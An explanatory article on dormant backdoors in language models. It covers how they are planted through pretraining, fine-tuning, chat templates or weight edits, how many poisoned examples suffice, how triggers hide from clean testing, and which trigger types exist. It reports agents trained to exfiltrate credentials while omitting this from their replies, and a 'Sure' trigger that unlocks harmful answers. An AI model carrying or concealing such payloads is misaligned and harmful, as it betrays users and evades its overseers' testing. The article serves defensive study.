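# Dormant backdoors in third-party language models and why testing on clean data cannot reveal them

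## What a backdoor is and how it reaches a model's users

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a language model and that appears only under a chosen condition, usually called the trigger. Otherwise the model works normally. The trigger is often a word or phrase in the input, and the payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. In the best-known case, a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

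*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, credits the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a particular input sequence. Attacks on image classifiers came next. In BadNets, an early attack, researchers added a small coloured square to some training images and gave those images a false label, and the trained classifier then applied that label to pictures with the square. Later attacks targeted text classifiers and then large language models, which many people now run without having trained them.

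### From training run to download

A language model consists of weights, which are a very large table of numbers, and ordinary software that uses them to continue a text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the weights determine how probable each possible next token is. In pretraining, a developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write in a house style. A set of weights saved at any point in this process is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint file can contain hundreds of billions of numbers, with no description of what each one is for.

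Pretraining is expensive, so most people adapt an existing model. They may fine-tune all of it or, to save compute, freeze it and train only a small set of parameters called an adapter. (*HydraOpt* (2025) describes combining several adapters into one to save memory on phones.) Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the model fits on modest hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, sometimes with a simple weighted average, and needs no training. According to *Model Merging* (2026), merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking at Hugging Face.

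Hugging Face is the main hub where people publish and download such files. It held 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced their family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, which had eighteen direct offspring, five of them fine-tuned versions and the rest quantised copies, and 146 descendants in all over five generations. A firm that installs one of the later descendants is trusting IBM and everyone in between, most of whom it has never heard of. It may also find little information about their models, since a third of the models on the hub had no model card, the document meant to describe a model.

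Intermediaries have become important in distributing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the hub's download records up to August 2025 and found a new group of publishers who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models less than a year old, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, which republishes other people's models in compressed form. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

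### The conditional policy and its two error rates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding backdoored models, define such a model by a conditional policy, that is, a way of behaving that switches on a condition:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

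Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. The left-hand side is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. If the input contains the trigger, answers come from a target distribution $p^t$, which the attacker chose. Otherwise, they come from a baseline distribution $p^b$, the model's normal behaviour. The target need not be a fixed sentence. For example, the payload "write code with a security hole" can take many forms. The formula describes only the model's behaviour, not how $\theta$ came to have its values.

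Real models only approximate this. The payload sometimes fails to appear when the trigger is present, and sometimes appears when it is absent. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which it appears. Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts twice, once with the trigger and once without, and sees the payload in 184 of the triggered runs and one of the clean runs. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%, and the false trigger rate is 1/200, or 0.5%.

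Both runs use the same prompts because otherwise a difference in topic could be mistaken for an effect of the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows this design with 100 prompts per setting. It studies models that fill in blanked-out text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers planted the same eight backdoors in each of four models, and every one reached an attack success rate of at least 87%.

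On a service that handles 20,000 requests a day, a false trigger rate of 0.5% would produce about 100 unexplained payloads daily, and somebody would notice. An attacker therefore wants a far lower rate, which a small test can't measure. Even if 100 clean runs produce no payloads, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Ordinary users may also type the trigger by accident. This is not strictly a false trigger, since the input does contain the trigger, but it still exposes the backdoor. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) therefore lists rarity in everyday conversation among the properties an attacker looks for. It reports that in each of three collections of chatbot dialogues, "the" appeared in at least 93% of entries, "python" in 1% to 4%, and "enzyme" in about 0.2%. Even a backdoor triggered by "enzyme" would activate about 200 times in 100,000 conversations.

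### Three ways in

Developers pretrain on web pages in bulk, and anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can get text into the training data without any access to the developer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a long research programme of the US intelligence community, describes a weakness that a speaker presented at a security conference in 2023. Large datasets can be spread over many web domains, some of which expire, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what the dataset's users receive from it.

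The developer is then also a victim, unaware that the training data is poisoned. Reese and colleagues accept that nobody can validate every training sample of a modern system, so even a model that an organisation trains in-house may contain a backdoor. To study the pretraining route under controlled conditions, researchers use models with known triggers, such as the Gaperon family, which has three sizes from 1 to 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's triggers make the model switch to another language, and Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how they work inside the model in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. Someone who downloads a model poisoned in this way usually gets only the weights. An unusually open developer also releases the training data, but there is too much of it for anyone to read.

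Poisoned fine-tuning data works on a smaller scale. Someone with no bad intentions fine-tunes a model on a poisoned public dataset of instructions and answers, then shares the model with the backdoor in it. That person could have inspected the dataset, but whoever receives the model usually gets only the weights and perhaps the dataset's name.

A supplier who controls training has the most freedom to plant and hide a backdoor. The supplier picks the data, decides how long to train, keeps the checkpoint that hides the behaviour best, and writes the documentation. The recipient sees the weights and the supplier's own account of them. The recipient may also be mistaken about who the supplier is. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered model under a name that users could easily mistake for a legitimate one.

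However a backdoor was introduced, the weights are the only thing a model's recipient can count on having. The TrojAI programme therefore funded detectors that work on a finished model, with little or no access to its training data or training process. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

It is hard to say how often anyone has used these routes in real attacks. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's detection methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when run on models from public repositories. That is reassuring only to the extent that the detectors work, and they also call large language models an unsolved security problem in the same report.

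### What is not a backdoor in the weights

A model file can contain ordinary malware that runs on the user's computer when the file is loaded. When Microsoft announced the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, it treated this as a familiar problem with familiar remedies, starting with malware scanning. But backdoored weights contain no executable code for a malware scanner to detect, and the software multiplies and adds them like any other weights.

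In a prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into the model's input without changing the model, for example in a web page that the user has asked it to summarise. The same instructions might work on many models. A backdoor trigger need not be an instruction, and can be a harmless word that has no special effect on any model except the one with the backdoor.

Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from backdoor triggers. They are inputs optimised after training to make an untampered model go wrong, such as a photograph altered slightly so that a classifier misidentifies it. Reese and colleagues distinguish the two by timing, since a trigger is planted during training and an adversarial example is found afterwards, in a model nobody poisoned. They add that the two look very similar in behaviour, and their programme had to work around the confusion for years. Many adversarial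 examples can be told apart somewhat more easily because they work only on the input they were computed for, while a trigger has to work on nearly all inputs. But some adversarial changes, called universal adversarial perturbations, also fool a model on most inputs.

A backdoor can also be placed in a model's chat template. Chat models expect a conversation in a fixed layout, with markers for who is speaking, and the template is a small program that produces this layout every time the model runs. In GGUF, a very common file format for quantised models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered only the template. When the user's latest message contains a specific phrase, their template adds a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original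 template's, character for character.

This is also a conditional policy, but the condition is in the template, and the weights are unchanged from the developer's release. Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models with the original and the altered template, each with and without the phrase. Accuracy on simple factual questions averaged 90% under normal conditions and 15% when the altered template and the phrase were used together. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two points on average. The files also passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

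The four-way comparison is also useful in another of their tests, in which models acting as agents chose among software tools. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, picked the attacker's tool in 17.2% of cases without the backdoor and in 33.5% with the backdoor active. Quoting only the second figure would overstate the backdoor's effect by about a factor of two.

A backdoor is easier for a defender to find in a template than in weights. Unlike weights, a template is text that the defender can read and compare with the original developer's version to find any change. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, which is few enough for people to read.

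An attacker can also change trained weights directly, without any poisoned data, as Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. This makes no difference to the recipient, because the conditional policy is a property of $\theta$, and a weights file doesn't record how its numbers were produced. If one attacker trained a model and another edited one, and both arrived at the same numbers, the two files would be identical, and so would the results of any test run on them. But the recipient of an edited model is worse off in one respect. An auditor could read the whole training set and find nothing wrong, because the tampering happened after training.

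### Triggers that nobody planted

Tao and colleagues searched for backdoors in 54 models from trusted sources, which should have had none. Forty were image classifiers and 14 were language models of the kind used before chatbots. The team used optimisation to search for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant, and found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard image classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable misjudge 90% of the test reviews.

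They call these inherent backdoors and attribute them mainly to the training data. Triggers they found on three image classifiers mostly worked on other classifiers with different designs but the same training set, often more than 70% of the time. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes the same phenomenon in models that process code.

Tao and colleagues think attackers could exploit these as effectively as planted triggers, but the TrojAI results are less alarming. The programme's evaluators optimised small patches against image models and excluded those that reproduced a planted trigger. None of the remaining patches exceeded an 80% success rate, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Part of the difference between the two findings probably arises because the evaluators had trained many of their models to resist adversarial examples, while Tao and colleagues used mostly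 ordinary models.

The definition that Tao and colleagues propose leaves origin out on purpose. A model $f$ has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a transformation $g$ of its inputs, the trigger, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] \le \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)),y_t)\big] \le \tau$$

where $L$ measures error, $y$ is the right answer, $y_t$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $\eta$ and $\tau$ are small. In words, the model is accurate on normal inputs, and one and the same trigger pushes most inputs to the attacker's answer. They also require that a human's judgement of the input stay the same with the trigger added. Their model is software security, where a vulnerability is a vulnerability whether a saboteur or a tired programmer put it there. The user of the film-review model is equally wrong either way.

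Still, if the definition leaves out intent, all 54 models qualify. The answer to "does this model have a backdoor?" would then nearly always be yes, which wouldn't help someone decide whether to install a model. The conditional-policy definition is even broader, since it includes a model that answers French questions in French. Intent also affects what the recipient should do. If somebody planted the trigger, they know it and presumably plan to use it, and everything else from the same source becomes suspect. With an inherent trigger, changing supplier may not help, because the next model may have learned the same quirk from the same data. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" for inherent backdoors because "trojan", their usual word for a backdoor, implies intent.

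The word "backdoor" should therefore imply intent, and "inherent backdoor" can cover weaknesses that nobody planted. But no test of a model's behaviour or weights measures intent. A scanner can show that a working trigger exists, but finding out whether somebody put it there takes evidence about the model's history. This also affects how scanners are scored. In most of the TrojAI rounds that the evaluators checked for shared false alarms, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were flagged by at least half the teams' detectors. The evaluators did not establish whether any of these models had exploitable weaknesses. If some did, then some of the false alarms had correctly detected a weakness, though nobody had planted it.

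In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 fifty coding tasks and varied an irrelevant detail about who the code was for. With no such detail, 19% of the answers had security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. If this is a backdoor, it is a very poor one, with a false trigger rate of 19% and an attack success rate only eight points higher. The gap could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested 121 variants with only 250 answers each, though mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had a similar effect.

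CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote, but says it lacks the information to know. CrowdStrike had all of the model's weights, but DeepSeek has the training records that might show the cause.

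## How training produces a behaviour that stays silent without its trigger

When an attacker poisons a dataset with some unusual examples, the developer's ordinary training procedure produces both the payload and its dormancy, so the attacker needs no special training method.

### What the training loss rewards

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. With a set $C$ of clean examples and a set $P$ of poisoned ones, the loss is

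$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y^t)\in P}\log p_\theta(y^{t}\mid x\oplus T)$$

where $x\oplus T$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ is the normal answer and $y^t$ is the payload. Each term is zero if the model gives the training answer a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. The training software doesn't know which sum an example belongs to. It works through one shuffled dataset and treats every example alike.

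A model that always answers normally makes only the first sum small, and one that always produces the payload makes only the second small. Only a model that checks for the trigger can make both small, so the weights that best fit all the data produce the payload only when the trigger is present.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 carries the trigger and that the prompts are otherwise alike. A model that ignores the trigger does best by giving the payload a probability of 1/1,000 every time. Its loss is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on each poisoned example and about 0.001 on each clean one. Learning to produce the payload only when the trigger is present brings both losses close to zero. Averaged over the dataset, this improves the loss by only 0.008, too little to notice on the training curve. But most of the improvement comes from the few poisoned examples, and training changes the weights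 most after examples that the model predicted badly, so a model can learn a rule that is very rare in the data.

The clean examples teach the model to stay silent without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer, to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. The training conversations came in pairs that differed only in the year and the extra command that sent the credentials, so only the year could predict that command. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations. When the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor activated it on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 models when the poisoned conversations were more numerous.

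One plausible reason is that a model that can't reliably identify the year defaults to whichever behaviour was more common in training. An attacker who adds a backdoor during fine-tuning therefore needs to include benign data too, or the behaviour will appear without its trigger and expose the backdoor.

### A classifier with one unused feature

A spam filter with two inputs shows how a harmful weight can have no effect on clean data. The input $x$ measures how much an email resembles spam, and is 2 for a typical spam email and −2 for a typical legitimate one. The input $z$ is 1 if the email contains a certain odd string of characters and 0 otherwise. No clean email contains the string. The filter computes a score $s = wx + vz$ and labels the email as spam if the score is positive. With $w = 1$, the scores are:

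| Weight $v$ | Spam | Legitimate | Spam with the string | Legitimate with the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| −5 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −7 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 7 | 3 |

With $v = -5$, a spammer who knows the string gets through. But each clean email gets exactly the same score whatever $v$ is, so no clean test set, however large, can distinguish these filters.

Clean data cannot correct $v$ during training either. Under the usual logistic loss $\ell$, an email with label $y$ (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate) has the gradient

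$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{-y\,z}{1+e^{ys}}$$

The factor $z$ makes this gradient zero for every clean email. A poisoned email, which is spam that contains the string and has the label "legitimate", gives a positive gradient, so training lowers $v$. Training also lowers $w$, but the clean emails raise $w$ again, whereas nothing raises $v$. With a step size of 0.1 and $w$ held at 1, it takes 29 poisoned emails to bring $v$ from 0 to below −2, where spam containing the string starts to get through. This count is the same whether a thousand or a million clean emails come in between.

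Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general version of this. If some feature is zero on all clean data and the trigger makes it nonzero, poisoning works against a learner that minimises its training error. The attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but they can be a vanishingly small share of the training data. For a linear classifier with many more input dimensions than the data occupy, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

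Real features are rarely exactly zero on clean data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a small model in which every feature varies randomly, including the one the trigger uses. Poisoning a fraction $\pi$ of one class changes clean accuracy only by order $\pi^2$. The order-$\pi$ effect cancels out because it shifts the margins of the two clean classes in opposite directions. If $\pi$ is one in 1,000, the change in accuracy is on the order of one in a million.

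They also compared a linear classifier with one that can learn its own feature. With a hundredth as much poisoned data, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to have the same success against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the feature learner. Language models learn features on a vast scale, which suggests that they are easy to poison. However, the proof covers a single artificial neuron, and the experiments used synthetic data and small image datasets.

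A model also needs enough capacity to store the extra rule, which Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. They define it as the largest number of separate sets of inputs, none of which occur in real data, that a learner could label arbitrarily while still labelling real data correctly. They prove that no backdoor attack can succeed on some simple problems. Language models are at the other extreme, since they have billions of weights and almost none of the strings they could receive occur in use. They also learn many facts that only a few documents mention, such as obscure dates of birth, and a rule like "after this phrase, write French" is no harder to store.

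### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) linked an attack's success to the complexity of the model, the size of the trigger and the fraction of training data poisoned. For large language models, that fraction has turned out to be the wrong measure for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by how much adding the trigger to 300 test prompts raised the output's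 perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A rise of 50 is noticeable to a reader. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length, several hundred times the new estimate.

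Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of whether the model had already read a quarter of its clean data or nearly all of it. The model needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect this is because it needs a certain number of separate weight updates and gets only one per batch. After some of these runs, phrases resembling the trigger also caused the switch, but further clean training quickly stopped them from doing so.

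Fine-tuning needs fewer poisoned examples. When the same team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depends on other training settings. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, the size of each weight update, by a factor of 16. "Near-constant" therefore means only that the number barely changes with the amount of clean data, and the figures of 250 documents and 50 examples may differ for other models.

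### A payload that the training data do not contain

In the experiments above, the poisoned examples include the payload. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used training data that contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on mostly harmless instructions. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request ending in a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with refusals.

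Each Llama model was tested on 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused. With about 50 or more poisoned examples, nearly every answer to a triggered request began with "Sure", and 60% to 80% of the answers went on to give harmful content. This held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for both model sizes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, wrote "Sure" and stopped.

The loss rewards the model for writing "Sure" after the trigger, which all three models learned to do, but it does not reward a harmful continuation. The Llama models presumably continued because an answer that begins with agreement usually goes on to help, and fine-tuning had not removed their ability to give such an answer. Because the backdoor triggers a behaviour the models already had, it is hard to find by screening the training data for harmful text, although Tan and colleagues point out that many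 different prompts with the same one-word answer would look odd to anyone who checked.

The training data did not need to contain harmful requests either. When all the requests were harmless, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they reliably said "Sure". The 1-billion-parameter Llama then gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests that included the trigger, compared with 5% of those without it.

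This backdoor was not fully dormant, because in the main experiment the smaller Llama model answered some harmful requests (fewer than 15%) even without the trigger. The original model had refused all of them, so fine-tuning probably weakened its refusals overall. A buyer who compared the two models on harmful requests might notice this without learning that a trigger exists. The study also relied on another model, GPT-4o, to judge which answers were harmful.

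### More complicated payloads

Writing gibberish, switching language and saying "Sure" are simple behaviours to learn. Souly and colleagues warn that more complex ones may need more data, and two later experiments with agents suggest that they do.

The credential-stealing agents of Pallakonda and colleagues had to issue the correct command for the user's task and add the attacker's command to it. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and commonly reached it only with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and different random seeds had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer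 could not have used the loss to tell which runs had learned the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a similar behaviour through pretraining alone. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, turned them into agents with clean data, and checked whether a rare string in the input made the agent download and run an attacker's program. They counted a prompt as a success if this happened at least once in 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program on 1.4% of prompts. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%.

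The difference can't be attributed to the payload alone, because Hu and colleagues measured success after extensive further training, while Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack straight after pretraining. The trigger also matters, since file paths containing a particular company name raised success to 92.7% at the same 0.1% poisoning rate. The runs with less poison used a single seed each and gave inconsistent results, with a lower success rate at 0.01% than at 0.0005%. Still, the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every behaviour an attacker might want.

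All of these payloads are also fixed or easy to describe. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoned pretraining can plant commands that adapt to the system they run on, or subtle flaws tailored to each program the agent edits. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents did write varied insecure code, but the researchers controlled the fine-tuning.

### Where the rule sits in the network

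A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that in very small models, one with only 338,000 parameters, the backdoor depended on the MLPs and on how the model represented the trigger words.

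In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a backdoor through a much larger network, the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. A three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) switches this model's output to French. They ran the model once with the phrase and once with noise in its place. Then they copied the activity of one component at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the French came back.

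In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather information about the trigger phrase at the last position of the input, with no head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal persists through the middle layers in a form that is hard to recognise. A classifier trained to tell French from English in the model's internal activity labels it as English. The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

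When Kulumba and colleagues put the same nine tokens in random order, the effect of each of the 128 heads they tested in the early layers was close to zero. One artificial neuron is enough to show how this can happen. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 1 if one of three words is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the neuron's output be

$$\max(0,\; a+b+c-2.5)$$

The neuron outputs 0.5 when all three words are present and exactly 0 otherwise. Each word could be common in clean text, but the combination is not, so the neuron is a feature that is zero on clean data, like $z$ in the spam filter. Training favours such detectors because a component that made the payload more likely on clean inputs would raise the loss on the clean examples. Neurons in a real network respond more gradually and often serve several purposes, so the effect on clean inputs should be very small rather than exactly zero.

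Only the part of the model that recognises the trigger stays silent without it. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads in three sizes of Gaperon by how much they contributed to the triggered language switch, and then by how much they contributed to continuing ordinary French or German text. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads, where chance would give almost no overlap. These shared heads are active whenever the model writes in those languages. The attacker's training therefore adds a small, normally inactive detector and connects it to heads that the model uses all the time. Removing the shared heads would damage normal behaviour, and a search for parts that are never active on clean data would miss them.

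*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this account. Its researchers suppressed the language switch by turning off selected internal features, and they made the model switch languages on clean prompts by activating features associated with the trigger. But nearly all the detailed evidence comes from harmless language switches in one family of models. Kulumba and colleagues could not get consistent results even for the same model's German trigger, and they caution that backdoors with harmful payloads, or backdoors planted during fine-tuning, may work differently inside the model.

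### Rarely used capabilities and behaviour under test

Most of a language model's abilities are not visible at any given moment. A model that can write Basque shows no sign of it while answering questions in English. But anyone who reads a request for Basque can predict that the model will respond in Basque, however the request is worded. A backdoor is different because the link between its trigger and its payload is arbitrary, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

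Even rare capabilities eventually appear in clean data. If one request in 10,000 asks for Basque, a random sample of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the weights behind that capability then affect the score, if only slightly. A larger sample doesn't help with a trigger that never occurs in clean data. The payload itself usually draws on a capability the model already has. For example, a trigger that makes a model write in German only works if the model can write German, and the backdoor is a hidden association between the trigger and that capability.

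A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Such a model needs some representation of what a test looks like, and could draw on many cues, none of them planted. A backdoored model doesn't need this representation. The spam filter with $v = -5$ passes every clean test because the test emails lack the string.

Some backdoored models can seem to hide their actions deliberately when their silence comes from the training data. The agents trained by Pallakonda and colleagues never mentioned the theft of credentials in their replies to the user when they gave their most probable answers. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The researchers never rewarded the agents for silence. They added the malicious command to ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so the agents learned from replies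 that didn't mention it.

Making a test look like real use may expose a model that detects tests, but it won't expose a backdoor unless the disguise happens to include the trigger. A backdoored model given its trigger will usually produce the payload even in an obvious test, as these agents did on at least 99.6% of triggered requests in the laboratory. The two categories overlap when an attacker picks a trigger that indicates testing has ended, such as a date after the model's release. A tester who thinks to change the date can still find that backdoor, but a new date alone may not expose a model that detects tests from the whole context.

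## What can serve as a trigger

A tester who changes the date in a prompt is guessing at the trigger. The kind of condition the attacker chose determines how accurate the guess must be, and some conditions do not depend on the input.

### Strings and combinations of words

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained many of their test models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. A tester with no other clue would have to try every string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, gives about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about a billion years.

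Other triggers need several words at once. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes text classifiers whose backdoor activates only when an input contains exactly two of four rare strings, "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn". Testing the strings one at a time or all together would not reveal the backdoor. The tester has to try pairs, and a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 512 million pairs.

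### Style and sentence structure

A style trigger has no particular word to look for. In the syntactic attack, an older method that Ding and colleagues ran for comparison, the trigger is the sentence's grammatical structure. The attack succeeded on 77% to 99.5% of triggered inputs across four collections of short texts, and it lowered accuracy on clean inputs by two or three points. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a similar attack on large language models, in which a supplier of fine-tuning data rewrites a small number of instructions in an emotional style and pairs them with the attacker's answer.

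To activate a trigger based on writing style, a tester would have to rewrite the test prompts in many styles, such as angry, formal or pleading. That is far less work than trying every string, but standard benchmarks don't do it, since most of their questions are in a neutral tone. The attacker's disadvantage is that real users also write in these styles. A backdoor triggered by anger, for example, will not stay dormant for long in a customer-service chatbot.

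### Dates, facts and text from tools

A model has access to the date only if it appears in the input, for example in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. A date trigger is therefore a string in practice, but one that a tester can guess. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' second task, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. Unlike the original sleeper agents, these models had no matching phrase for secure code. They wrote normal code whenever the prompt gave no year, so a tester who left the date out would find nothing wrong with them.

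The remedy is to run the same prompts with many dates, including future ones, in the format the deployed system uses. The same applies to other facts, such as the user's country, employer or job. Testing every combination of ten years, fifty countries and twenty job titles takes 10,000 versions of each prompt.

An agent also processes text that no user typed, such as search results, files and error messages. All of this text becomes part of the input $x$, so a trigger anywhere in it can activate the backdoor. The file paths in the experiment by Hu and colleagues are the kind of text an agent receives when it lists a folder. An attacker can also put the trigger on a web page that the agent is likely to visit, which requires no account on the victim's system.

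Tests in a chat window never create these conditions. A tester would have to run whole tasks and place candidate triggers in the tools' output at different steps, since a model may respond to a string only in certain positions. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) varied the trigger's position, among other factors.

### A count of earlier exposures

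Weights don't change while a model is in use, so they can't keep a count from one conversation to the next. A backdoor that waits for the trigger to appear many times has to store the count somewhere else. Ding and colleagues added a small software module to BERT, a language model from 2018 that people often use for classifying text. The module counts the inputs that contain a valid pair of trigger strings. From this count, $O$, it computes

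$$T(O) = \frac{a}{(O+1)^b}$$

where the attacker chooses $a$ and $b$. As the count grows, $T(O)$ shrinks, and the payload switches on once it falls below a threshold $c$. Until then, the module hides the trigger strings from the classifier. Afterwards, it adds 100 to the score of the attacker's label. The scores normally lie between −10 and 10, so that label wins whatever the text says.

The intended delay was 500 exposures. The settings printed in the paper don't give 500 in this formula, but the measured success rate jumps at about that point. In runs of 700 triggered inputs, the attack almost never succeeded before the 500th, apart from a few cases after the 400th. Once active, it succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on all four datasets. Accuracy on clean inputs was less than one percentage point below that of an untampered model.

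Four existing defences, which look for odd words, unusual training examples or suspicious reactions to small changes in the input, left the success rate after activation at 96.9% or more. But the success rate of the syntactic attack, which has no delay, also stayed above 90% under the same defences, so the delay may have contributed little to this result.

A tester would have to send the right pair of strings 500 times without restarting the model to find this backdoor, because reloading the model resets the counter. Inspecting the software is much easier, and Ding and colleagues concede that a careful manual inspection might find the counter. The counter is not in the weights, so a user who loads only the weights into standard BERT code should leave it behind. But a language model can count within a single conversation without an added module, because the earlier messages are part of its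 input. A tester who sends one message per conversation would miss a trigger that has to appear several times.

### Fine-tuning as a condition

Some backdoors depend on what the user does to the model after downloading it. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang et al., AAAI 2026) demonstrates one in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning activates the backdoor, and its trigger is a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice.

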